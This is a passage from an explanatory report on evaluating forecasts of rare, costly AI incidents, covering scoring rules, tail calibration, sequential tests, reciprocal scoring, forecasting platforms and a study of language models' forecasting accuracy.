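**Less severe incidents.** If the chance of a loss above y falls in proportion to y^−1.5, about 32 times as many losses exceed $100 million as exceed $1 billion. If Low's forecasts were ten times too low at both levels, the logarithmic score would reach an expected t of 2 after only about 330 system-years using the $100 million threshold, instead of 10,800 using the $1 billion threshold. But a forecaster can be right about $100 million losses and wrong about $1 billion ones. Someone who gives the correct chance of a loss above $100 million but believes the exponent α is 2.5 instead of 1.5 will give a chance of a loss above $1 billion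 that is ten times too low, as Low's is.

Scoring the sizes of the losses as well as their number would expose that error. Reaching an expected t of 2 takes about 73 losses above $100 million, or 2,300 system-years. This is still much less than 10,800, but it assumes that moderate and enormous losses follow the same power law. If the largest losses have different causes, such as an attack that spreads between systems, the smaller ones may be poor evidence about them.

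**Near misses.** Take the earlier example of an intrusion that has a 1-in-50 chance of happening each year and then a 1-in-20 chance of causing the $1 billion loss. One rival forecasts 1 in 500 for the intrusion and 1 in 20 for the loss. Another forecasts 1 in 50 and 1 in 200. Both therefore give the loss the same yearly chance as Low, 1 in 10,000. Scoring whether intrusions happen, including those that do no damage, would expose the first rival's mistake in about 530 system-years under the logarithmic score. It would never expose the second rival's mistake, because that rival's intrusion forecast is correct. The evaluator would have to follow about 207 intrusions to see which ones led to the loss, which takes about 10,300 system-years and ten severe incidents, almost as many as scoring the losses alone.

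Near misses therefore help tell forecasters apart when they disagree about how often trouble starts, but not when they disagree about how often safeguards stop it. For the comparison to work, the evaluator also has to find near misses as reliably as the forecasters assumed, which is harder than finding a $1 billion loss.

**Weaker systems.** Uesato and colleagues trained a model on the failures of earlier versions of an AI agent, which failed more often than the final one. They used the model to predict which starting conditions were dangerous, then tested the final agent on them. Finding a crash in a driving simulator took 198 times fewer attempts than with random testing, and finding a fall by a simulated humanoid took 3,100 times fewer. The approach assumes that weaker agents fail in related ways. Even if they do, their failures mainly help the model learn which situations are dangerous,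 and the final agent's overall failure rate remains hard to learn from them, as Uesato and colleagues point out. The four forecasters disagree about that overall rate.

With 5,000 systems, it takes about four years to collect 19,700 system-years of data, but shared causes can make much of that data redundant. If each flaw always struck ten systems at once, we would expect only two separate events in that time instead of 20 independent incidents, with a 14% chance of no incident at all. The evaluator would then need about ten times as much data.

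Much weaker links also matter. If incidents at any two of m systems have correlation ρ in a given year, the variance of the average score difference is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be without correlation. Suppose an incident at one system doubles the chance of an incident at each of the others that year, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The correlation is then only about 0.001, but with 5,000 systems the variance is six times as large. Telling Accurate from Low under squared error would take about 24 years instead of four. Adding more systems could never reduce the time below about 20 years, because the shared causes would still vary from year to year.

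An ordinary Diebold–Mariano test that treated all 5,000 systems as independent would not account for this. The evaluator should add up the score differences for systems that could fail together, such as those running the same model, and treat each total as one observation.

An evaluator can get more observations by scoring forecasts over more years. Outcomes from different years may be closer to independent than outcomes from more copies of the same system. But combining years assumes that the danger and the forecasters' methods stay much the same. If developers replace their models every year, a result based on 20 years of data will mostly describe forecasts for models that are no longer in use, and the forecasters may have changed their methods since then.

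### Tests that allow checking at any time

An evaluator who has to wait years for data will want to check the results before all of it arrives. With ordinary tests, each check adds another chance of wrongly finding a difference. In a simulation in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021), a test with a nominal error rate of 5% did so 12% of the time when the evaluator checked at three points along the way and stopped at the first significant result.

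Henzi and Ziegel instead use e-values, which work like a series of bets against a hypothesis. Suppose we want to test whether Low is at least as good as Accurate under the logarithmic score. The bettor starts with $1 and stakes it on the true frequency being 10 per 10,000, as Accurate says, rather than the break-even frequency of 3.9 per 10,000. The bettor's money is multiplied by

- 0.001/0.00039 = 2.56 after each incident, and
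- 0.999/0.99961 = 0.9994 after each quiet system-year.

If Low is at least as good, the bettor can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check after every system-year and declare Accurate better as soon as the total reaches $20. If Accurate is right, the bettor would reach $20 in about 9,100 system-years at the average growth rate. Under the Brier score, where the break-even frequency is 5.5 per 10,000, it would take about 20,000. By the normal approximation, a one-sided test at a date fixed in advance would have an even chance of a significant result after about 7,300 system-years, or about 13,300 under the Brier score.

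This method also does not make Low the winner after a short period without incidents. A bettor who backs Low against Accurate gains only about 0.03% in each incident-free system-year, and needs about 10,300 of them in a row to reach $20. By contrast, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is infinite in Low's favor after only a few.

Henzi and Ziegel acknowledge that e-values generally detect real differences less often than ordinary tests do with the same amount of data. They also test the strong hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good as the other in every period. Rejecting it shows only that this forecaster was worse in at least one period, which may not be enough to choose between two forecasters whose methods change over time.

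Coelho's method instead gives a range for the average score difference that stays valid however often the evaluator checks it. It covers quantile and interval forecasts and requires no assumption about how the outcomes are distributed. In simulations, it needed about two to three times as much data as a Diebold–Mariano test to find a real difference equally often. Other sequential methods did much worse on rare outcomes. One that used only the largest possible score differences, not their variance, needed at least 50 times as much data for 99.5% intervals. Another, which relied on a large-sample approximation, wrongly found a difference at some point in more than half the runs for 99% intervals.

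For incidents that share a cause, *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) develops tests that stay valid as new clusters of related outcomes arrive. The evaluator would update the evidence once for each group of systems that could fail together, so one flaw that caused ten systems to fail would not count as ten independent incidents.

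## What can no scoring rule establish about extreme incidents?

Waiting for more data helps only if the disputed incidents eventually happen and somebody records them. Some are decades away, and others would leave nobody to score the forecasts. A forecast can also score almost perfectly on a record of any length and still be badly wrong about losses larger than any recorded.

### Why scores can't pin down the tail

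The extreme value index is a common measure of how heavy a tail is. For a Pareto distribution it equals 1/α, so in the version of the running example where costs vary, the true index is 0.67 and Mild's is 0.33. Tails that shrink exponentially have an index of zero. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that if forecasters report only this index, no scoring function can make the true value the unique best report.

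The proof mixes two distributions. Suppose a share λ of incidents comes from a distribution with an index of 0.67, and the rest from one with an index of 0.33. For any λ above 0, the heavier tail eventually dominates, so the mixture's index is 0.67. Now suppose some scoring function made the true index the unique best report. Reporting 0.33 must then have the lower expected penalty when λ is 0, and reporting 0.67 must have the lower one when λ is 1. The expected penalty under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected penalties under its two parts, so the difference between the two reports' expected penalties changes linearly with λ and is zero at some λ between 0 and 1. The two reports tie at that λ even though the true index is 0.67, which contradicts the assumption.

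The same argument rules out scoring forecasts of the largest possible loss. The variance has no scoring function of its own, but an evaluator can calculate it from the mean and the mean of the squares, which both have one. But Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, the extreme value index can't be calculated this way from any finite list of quantities that have scoring functions.

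They also prove that, under any proper scoring rule, a forecast that gives a whole distribution can have a much heavier tail than the true distribution and still have an expected score as close as we like to the best possible one. Researchers already knew this about the threshold-weighted CRPS. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) later showed that using several scoring rules together doesn't avoid the problem.

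Suppose the cost of an incident follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $1 billion. A forecaster predicts a mixture of that distribution and the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and the same mean, giving the Pareto a weight of one in a million.

| Chance that an incident costs more than | Truth | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 37% | 37% |
| $10 billion | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
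| $20 billion | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 237 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 3 × 10⁴³ | 1 in 5.2 billion |

The forecast density is never less than 99.9999% of the true density, so the extra logarithmic penalty is at most about one millionth per incident. The extra CRPS is less than a hundredth of a cent. If instead the heavy-tailed mixture is true and the forecaster predicts the exponential distribution, the expected extra logarithmic penalty is still below one millionth. Making the Pareto share smaller shrinks these gaps further, but the two indices stay at zero and 0.67.

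A part of the tail that barely affects the score can still have a large effect on expected cost. Suppose a forecaster believes that one incident in 1,000 comes from a much worse group with an average cost of $1 trillion. That belief doubles the expected cost of an incident, but under the logarithmic score it adds only about 0.001 to the penalty for each ordinary incident. If the forecaster is right, we would expect to wait a million system-years for the first incident from that group.

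### What the theorem leaves possible

An evaluator can still catch a particular mistake despite the theorem. Mild's expected logarithmic penalty is 0.307 higher than Accurate's for each incident, because Mild is also wrong about losses of ordinary size. The theorem shows only that other forecasts with the wrong tail would incur almost no extra penalty.

An evaluator can also score the index after assuming a particular shape for the loss distribution. If everyone agrees that costs follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $333 million, the index is the mean of log(cost/$333 million), and squared error is consistent for a mean. The proof no longer applies, because a mixture of two Pareto distributions isn't a Pareto distribution. But this relies on an assumption about losses that nobody has seen.

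It is safer to forecast the chance that a loss exceeds a fixed sum, such as $10 billion. This is an ordinary probability, so any strictly proper rule can score it. Brehmer and Strokorb note that people often want the index only to estimate something else, such as a high quantile or expected shortfall. Evaluators can score a quantile directly, and they can score expected shortfall together with a quantile. But the result applies only to the chosen level.

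### Tail calibration

Evaluators can also check whether a forecaster's large losses occur as often as predicted, and whether they are as large as predicted. Allen and colleagues turn this into a definition. For a high threshold t, they compare two things:

- **Occurrence:** the number of losses above t, divided by the number the forecasts predicted. The ratio should be close to 1.
- **Severity:** the position of each loss y above t within the forecaster's own distribution of such losses, z = (F(y) − F(t))/(1 − F(t)). These values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a tenth of them lie above 0.9.

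A forecast is tail calibrated if both conditions hold more and more closely as t rises toward the largest possible loss. In the next table, we apply this check to a million system-years of the running example, with t set to $1 billion. We would expect 192 losses above that level.

| Forecaster | Predicted losses above $1 billion | Occurrence ratio | Share of losses in the forecaster's worst tenth |
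|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 192 | 1 | 10% |
| Low | 19 | 10 | 10% |
| High | 1,925 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Mild | 37 | 5.2 | 32% |
| Offset | 74 | 2.6 | 32% |

The last column separates Mild and Offset, who underestimate the size of large losses, from Low and High, who misjudge only how often they happen. Raising the threshold to $10 billion leaves Low's ratio at 10 but increases Mild's to 164. A ratio that keeps growing as the threshold rises is a sign that the forecast's tail is too light.

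Both conditions are necessary. Allen and colleagues describe a forecaster who knows how widely the danger varies between cases but assigns danger levels to them at random. This forecaster predicts the right number of large losses overall and so meets the first condition. But the largest losses come mostly from the most dangerous cases, and the forecasts for those cases are usually too mild, so the forecaster fails the second.

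The check can reveal faults that an average score misses. Allen and colleagues applied it to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They corrected a weather model's forecasts in two ways, one based on a logistic distribution and the other on a distribution designed for extremes. The logistic version had a CRPS about 1% better, but its tail was much too light, and statistical tests rejected it decisively at thresholds of 10 mm and 15 mm of rain. The other version did far better on these tests, although it also failed some at the 5% level. The tests treated all the forecasts as independent, which is doubtful for neighboring stations on the same day. The highest threshold was roughly the 99.5th percentile, so about 400 observations lay above it, far more than any record of billion-dollar AI incidents contains.

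A forecast can also pass ordinary calibration checks and still be miscalibrated in the tail. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) therefore proposes adding a penalty for tail miscalibration to the score that a model minimises in training.

Tail calibration doesn't get around the theorem, because it is defined by a limit and data exist only at finite thresholds. In the exponential example, the occurrence ratio would look normal until the threshold reached about $20 billion, and even under the heavier-tailed distribution only 1 incident in 237 million costs that much.

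The check is also a poor measure of how much a forecaster knows. Someone who gives every system the same, correct average distribution will pass, and so will someone who knows exactly which systems are dangerous. Evaluators can separate the two by repeating the check within groups of systems, such as those used in hospitals and those used in banks, but each group will contain fewer incidents. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't show which of two failing forecasters is better.

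### Events that nobody can score

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who wants to know the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. An adviser who expects payment at the end of the quarter has a strong incentive to say zero, because a bankrupt firm won't pay. Someone forecasting a global catastrophe has the same incentive, because a good score would be worth little to anyone afterwards.

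Scoring forecasts only when no disaster happens is the reverse of the forecaster's dilemma. It rewards people for ruling disaster out, so a forecast of "never" scores best. Forecasts of extinction have the same problem, because anyone left to score them will have a record without an extinction, however probable it was.

A proper scoring rule no longer gives forecasters an incentive to report their true beliefs when their chance of being scored depends on the outcome. Lehmann notes that the incentive remains if an evaluator scores only a small random fraction of forecasts, because this multiplies every expected penalty by the same constant.

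Acting on a forecast can also make it impossible to score. If a regulator halts a system because High considers it dangerous, nobody learns whether it would have caused the $1 billion loss. Other forecasts concern outcomes so distant that the forecasters may not live to see them.

### Forecasting other forecasters

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed scoring forecasters by how closely they predict the judgments of other skilled forecasters. The evaluator divides people with good track records into two teams that don't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize depends on the squared distance between the prediction and that median.

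Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue for using reciprocal scoring on risks to human survival. Forecasters get feedback within days instead of decades and can collect their prize before any catastrophe. The method also works for questions that never resolve, such as how much a policy would reduce a risk. They suggest pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal one.

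Reciprocal scoring also removes the noise discussed in earlier sections, because the target is the other team's median forecast rather than a yes-or-no outcome that is almost always "no". One question is enough to show that Low is closer than High to that median. But if the other team consists of Accurate, Low and Never, the median is Low's 1 in 10,000, and Accurate scores worse than both Low and Never under squared distance.

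These rules don't guarantee that forecasters will report their honest beliefs. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Agreement on any of these answers is stable, because nobody gains by switching alone. For the careful answer to be the only stable one, the forecasters must believe that at least one of them will always do the modeling, and that everyone who does it will reach the same answer.

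A second model has each forecaster care about the truth as well as the prize. If a is the weight she puts on the truth and b the weight on matching the others, her best report is

(a × her estimate of the truth + b × her guess of the others' average) / (a + b).

If she has no reason to think the others are biased, her two estimates are the same and she reports what she believes. But suppose she believes the chance of an incident is 10 in 10,000 and expects the others to say 1 in 10,000. If the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, she should report 1.9 in 10,000. A larger prize would move her report even closer to theirs.

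Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend choosing forecasters with strong track records, so that each team expects the other to be unbiased. Those records come mostly from short-term questions about politics and economics, so they may not reveal a bias the forecasters share about rare AI incidents.

Private information creates a similar problem. A forecaster who finds an important article in an obscure language might ignore it if the other team is unlikely to know about it. The proposed remedy is large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. But the finder must also persuade enough teammates to move the median.

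### Does it measure accuracy?

The main experimental evidence is encouraging but covers ordinary, short-range questions. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities less than four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned participants to groups and told one group that prizes would depend on accuracy, another that prizes would depend on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (people who had been exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments), and a third that winners would be drawn at random.

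| Median error, standardized | Scored on accuracy | Reciprocal scoring | Random prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle forecast only | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.34 |
| All five percentiles | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.32 |

(Lower is better.)

On the first measure, the small difference between accuracy scoring and reciprocal scoring could easily be due to chance. On the second, accuracy scoring did significantly better. Both beat the random prize on each measure. The second measure is a poor test of forecasts of extremes, though, because it adds up the squared distance from the outcome to each of the five percentiles. That isn't a consistent way to score percentiles, since a forecaster would do best by giving her mean for all five.

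Lehmann points out that participants in the experiment were predicting superforecasters' answers, rather than two equally skilled groups predicting each other. The participants may have trusted the superforecasters more than themselves, so guessing the panel's answer was much the same as guessing the truth. Experts might be less willing to defer to others and more able to collude.

Evidence on a related method, proxy scoring, is more relevant to rare events. Proxy scoring compares each forecast with a combination of everyone's forecasts, such as the mean. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, found it competitive with ordinary proper scoring on data from a geopolitical tournament when there were few questions. An alternative is most useful in that case, because *the forecasting proficiency test*, an article by a participant in an earlier tournament, estimates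 that it takes about 100 questions to distinguish skill from luck. Lehmann also describes a 2025 study of low-probability events by Atanasov and colleagues, in which forecasts rewarded by proxy scoring were significantly more accurate than unrewarded forecasts and about as accurate as those rewarded by the Brier score.

The strongest objection is that these methods reward agreement. Lehmann illustrates this with a game in which two players win if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better by writing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. In theory, such a game can reveal at most what everybody already knows. Predicting a group's median weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, because the group may be wiser than any one member. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also accept that two teams can agree because they share a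 misconception.

People can learn to exploit rewards for agreement. In a 2014 experiment that Lehmann reviews, players rewarded for matching reports soon coordinated on false reports that paid better. People who received a flat fee were more truthful. Coordination was easy because the game had many rounds and only two possible reports. Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods for questions without a verifiable answer and concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend them for use in science, policy or business.

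The largest application of reciprocal scoring to AI risk was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. It used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted the forecasts of superforecasters and of experts. Hadshar, writing with the institute, compared the median forecasts of all participants with those of the fifth of each group that had the best reciprocal scores.

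| Forecast for 2100 | All superforecasters | Top fifth of superforecasters | All AI experts | Top fifth of AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

Trusting only the fifth of experts with the best reciprocal scores would cut the experts' median forecast of extinction by a factor of more than 12, but that fifth contained just five people. Hadshar also reports that superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other, so they may have known what their colleagues thought. Reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions,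 but whether this holds over decades is unknown.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also propose breaking a distant risk into earlier events that evaluators can score within a few years. Their example for AI starts with performance on a software engineering test, then world economic growth, and ends with an existential catastrophe by 2070. As with near misses, a forecaster could get every early step right and still misjudge the chance that such advanced AI leads to catastrophe, and the early scores could not reveal the error.

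## How are AI incident forecasts scored now, and does the measure change the ranking?

Most AI incident forecasts that anyone can check within a few years are either statistical models' predictions of how many incidents a database will record or probabilities that people on public forecasting sites give for single events. Sidhu and colleagues describe incident forecasting as established practice in aviation, cybersecurity and shipping, but list it among the open problems for AI.

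### Forecasts of yearly counts

In 2025, a team at a forecasting hackathon modeled the number of incidents that the AI Incident Database records each year. They used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, allowed for faster growth from 2021, and gave recent years more weight. Their median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, with a 90% range of about 1,250 to 2,500 for 2030. The team described this as a 6- to 11-fold increase, measured from the 215 incidents in their data for 2024. Measured from their forecast for 2025, the increase is about 4- to 8-fold.

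The model was tested on three past years, each time fitted only to data from before that year. The baseline forecast was the average of the previous three years, scaled up by recent growth.

| Year | Recorded | Model's forecast | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
| Average error | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

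The model has the lower mean absolute error, but the baseline was closer in two of the three years, so the model's lead comes entirely from 2024. The model also has the lower root mean squared error, 18.4 against the baseline's 34.1. Absolute error is reasonable here because a count in the hundreds usually has a median close to its mean, unlike a loss that is nearly always zero.

The 90% ranges are harder to assess. They covered all three test years, but only because the team had adjusted the widths using those same years. Even without that adjustment, three years would be too few to show much, since ranges that cover only half of all outcomes would still cover all three years one time in eight.

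The 2025 forecast of 302 incidents was also too low, although part of that year's data was already available to the model. The database recorded 362 incidents, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so the forecast missed by 17%. The comparison isn't exact, because Stanford HAI gives 233 incidents for 2024 and the team used 215. Comparing growth rates partly corrects for this difference. The model predicted an increase of 40%, and the recorded increase was 55%.

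Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database keeps updating its counts for past years. If we replace the 2024 count of 215 with 233 and change nothing else, the model's average error rises to 21.7 and the baseline's to 32.4. The model still has the lower error, but the difference of 18 between the two counts is larger than the model's original error for 2024.

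The test also counts every incident equally, whether it is a misleading video or a death. Suppose the yearly total included the $1 billion losses from the 5,000 systems described earlier. Accurate would add five incidents to the forecast and Low would add half an incident. That difference of 4.5 incidents is less than a third of the model's average error, so a test on yearly totals would almost certainly not show which was right.

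### Metaculus and its lower limit

Forecasting sites can ask about severe incidents directly. One of the largest is Metaculus, where members of the public predict world events. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, as it stood in September 2025, describes two main scores, both based on the logarithmic score. Higher is better for both. On a yes-or-no question, the Baseline score works out as

100 × (1 + log₂ p),

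where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% therefore earns zero. The Peer score is based on the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's. Peer scores on a question add up to zero, like the rewards in the parimutuel gambling score, but forecasters can't gain by misreporting, because their own forecasts don't affect the scores they are compared with.

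Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. Accurate's forecast of 1 in 1,000 is at the lower limit. Low and Never would have to enter 0.1% too, so three of the four forecasters would tie whatever happened. In a year without an incident, High would score 98.6 and the others 99.9. In a year with an incident, High would score −564 and the others −897.

The site could still distinguish them by asking about many systems at once. If incidents are independent, Accurate would forecast a 63% chance of at least one incident among 1,000 such systems in a year, and Low would forecast 10%. High would enter the maximum of 99.9%, and Never would enter the minimum.

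For numerical questions, Metaculus adds 0.01 to the forecast density everywhere, then scores the logarithm of the result. This prevents enormous penalties. It also means that two forecasters who both assign a tiny density to a huge loss will get almost the same score if it happens, even if one density is many times the other.

Metaculus also averages each forecaster's score over the question's whole planned life, counting the time after an early resolution as zero. This matters for incidents because a question such as "will this happen before 2030?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes. If the site averaged only over the days before resolution, those days would get too much weight when an incident happened, and forecasters could exploit this by starting high and lowering their forecasts later.

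Metaculus asks about severe AI incidents, but its forecasters don't consider all of them rare. In early 2025, they gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage before 2032. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 20% a year for seven years. For 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage, they gave a 25% chance. On another question, they gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000.

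Each of these questions will produce at most one outcome, far too few to rank forecasters. Some mistakes can be found without an outcome. On Manifold, a prediction market that mostly uses play money, traders at that time gave a 56% chance of an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people before 2029 and a 55% chance of one killing at least 1,000, though the first can't be more likely than the second. Fewer than 15 people had traded on some of these questions.

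### ForecastBench and the Brier score

ForecastBench tests language models on questions about future events. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) states that ForecastBench and similar benchmarks report only measures for yes-or-no questions or single thresholds. Karger also helped create ForecastBench.

Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of the 6,402 questions in the original version. Just over half came from a database of armed conflict, 259 concerned science and technology, and there was no category for AI incidents. Even if all 259 had been about incidents with a 0.1% chance of happening, a model that predicted every outcome perfectly would have had an average Brier score only about 0.00004 better than an otherwise identical model that gave each incident the correct 0.1%.

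Paleka and colleagues illustrated this weakness with coin tosses and rare events. A benchmark that averages scores across both kinds of question will select models for their skill on the coin tosses.

Paleka and colleagues also warn against relying on calibration. In their example, 100 cardinals could become pope, and a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites and about 0.5% to each of the others. One of the five favorites wins, which is twice the forecast rate, so this forecaster looks badly calibrated. But the second forecaster's Brier score is 14% better than the first's, and the logarithmic score is 43% better. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting all three measures.

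The way researchers choose and resolve questions creates two more problems. Some benchmarks generate past questions from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. For AI incidents, this would repeat the forecaster's dilemma, because deployments without incidents rarely make the news. ForecastBench has scored models on unresolved questions by comparing their forecasts with the human crowd's. A model that finds the crowd's forecast online can match it without knowing anything about the event.

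### More capable models and longer horizons

For some forecasts, the choice of measure reverses the ranking. Merrill and colleagues tested 29 language models from seven providers to see whether the more capable ones also forecast better. They measured capability with an index of benchmark results and calculated its rank correlation with forecast accuracy. A correlation of +1 means that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 means that they always forecast worse.

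Their main test used FreeCiv, a strategy game in which civilizations grow, fight and sometimes collapse. The researchers froze each game, played by computer players, at one turn, gave the language models a written report on the state of the world, and asked what would happen later. The researchers used the Brier score for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a civilization's treasury would grow. Matching questions asked for the amount itself as five quantiles, from the 10% to the 90% level, and the researchers scored these with the CRPS.

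More capable models did better on the yes-or-no questions (correlation +0.45) but worse on the numerical questions at the longest horizon (correlation −0.42, 95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). The different question formats don't explain this reversal. Merrill and colleagues converted the numerical forecasts for the four quantities that often fell during a game, including treasury and territory, into probabilities of exceeding the median outcome. For these same forecasts, the correlation was +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under the CRPS.

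To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew faster and faster until a public health intervention cut transmission. The language models were given 60 days of unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. In a control test, the numbers grew linearly before a similar sudden drop. The researchers then used real data.

| Data | Correlation between capability and accuracy (CRPS) |
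|---|---|
| FreeCiv, shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| FreeCiv, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a drop | +0.61 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Twelve episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
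| Influenza in US regions | +0.14 |

The simulations suggest that more capable models do worse when growth accelerates and then breaks, and that a sudden drop alone doesn't make them do worse. Influenza fits this explanation, since its epidemics overshoot much less than severe measles outbreaks.

The COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation results are weaker evidence because the researchers chose those data knowing that the growth had ended. As they acknowledge, the results therefore can't show how often models would fail in practice. The measles data are better in this respect because they include all 1,339 combinations of state and season from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine, that had enough data and a peak of at least 50 cases. The models saw 12 weeks of data from each. For forecasts 16 weeks ahead, the correlation under the Brier score was positive at all nine thresholds that Merrill and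 colleagues tried.

### Where the reversal comes from

Most of the reversal comes from forecasts of the 90% level. For the four FreeCiv quantities that often fell, the correlation for these upper estimates dropped from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation for the 10% level hardly changed. More capable models detected the growth and projected it further, so their upper estimates could end up far above the actual values.

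However, most models' upper estimates were too low too often. Outcomes should fall below the 90% level 90% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time in the game at the longest horizon and only 21% of the time for measles at 16 weeks. The more capable models' upper estimates were better calibrated, but their average CRPS was worse because they sometimes overshot enormously in cases that turned out to be ordinary.

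For example, suppose the outcome is always 1,000 cases. One model's 90% estimate is always 800. Another's is 1,200 in 99 cases out of 100 and 1 million in the other. The first model always underestimates the outcome and the second never does, but the first gets the better quantile score. Its average penalty is 360, compared with about 2,040 for the second, nearly all of which comes from the estimate of 1 million. A Brier score can't exceed 1 for any forecast, so one wild estimate has much less influence on the average.

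The ranking can also change with the scale, even under the same scoring rule. If we take logarithms of the estimates and outcomes before scoring, the second model's penalty is about an eighth of the first's. The claim that "more capable models forecast worse" therefore depends partly on whether an error of a million cases should count a thousand times as much as an error of a thousand.

The results also depend on which models and questions are included. Excluding three Mistral models weakens the measles correlation at 16 weeks from −0.40 to −0.20. Without the treasury questions, the correlation for the game's other often-falling quantities is −0.26 at the longest horizon. However, keeping only the most capable model from each family of releases strengthens the overall correlation for the game from −0.42 to −0.68.

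A separate experiment compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When the models forecast simulated epidemics 210 days ahead, this training made the CRPS at least ten times worse in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It never made the CRPS that much worse when they forecast straight-line growth.

Telling the models what the numbers represented had mixed effects. For COVID-19, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. For hyperinflation, it didn't change, even though four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when asked about the episodes. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, wrote that a currency reform could end Brazil's hyperinflation, but its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

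These findings apply most directly to language models that forecast incident counts. Recorded AI incidents are growing quickly, but new rules or slower adoption could break that trend, so a model that extrapolates it could forecast far too many incidents. An evaluator who asked only whether next year's count would exceed this year's would miss that error.

The findings are much weaker evidence about rare losses, because a series that is nearly always zero has no growth curve to extend. The four forecasters in the running example would tie on the five quantile levels that Merrill and colleagues used, and also on the COVID-19 hub's 23. A test of language models on such losses would need to score forecasts of much higher quantiles or of the chance of exceeding a fixed sum, and it should include newer models.

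### Weather models that know about the same amount

The weather models that Biegert and colleagues tested show another way a measure can change the ranking. The physics-based model did best when only records that actually occurred counted, but worst at longer lead times under Taggart's version of squared error for extreme values, which also penalizes false alarms.

The ranking changed because this measure penalizes false alarms more heavily than misses. If the outcome exceeds the threshold by a and the forecast was below it, the penalty is a². If the forecast exceeds the threshold by a and the outcome falls short of it by b, the penalty is a² + 2ab. When a and b are equal, the penalty for a false alarm is three times the penalty for a miss. For heat records, false alarms made up 86% of the physics-based model's total penalty, while misses made up 58% of the penalty for Aurora, one of the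 AI models.

Biegert and colleagues then split the scores into discrimination and miscalibration. The four models had similar discrimination, though Pangu-Weather's was consistently worse, so their forecasts contained roughly the same information about which cases would break records. The models differed mainly in miscalibration, which is how much a user would need to correct their forecasts, and each measure penalizes it differently.

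The four forecasters in the running example are an extreme case of this. Each gives every system the same probability, so none can discriminate between systems, and they differ only in miscalibration. A measure that corrected each forecaster's probabilities before scoring, as one of the weather measures does, would score all four equally. It would suit a regulator who wants to know which systems to inspect first, but not an insurer who has to set prices from the uncorrected forecasts.

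### Errors in the incident records

Every score also depends on the record of what happened. The AI Incident Database counted 362 incidents in 2025. The OECD's monitor had averaged more than 300 a month and reached 435 in one month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. A forecast of yearly incidents that matched one record could be wrong by a factor of about ten against the other, which is as large as the difference between Accurate and Low.

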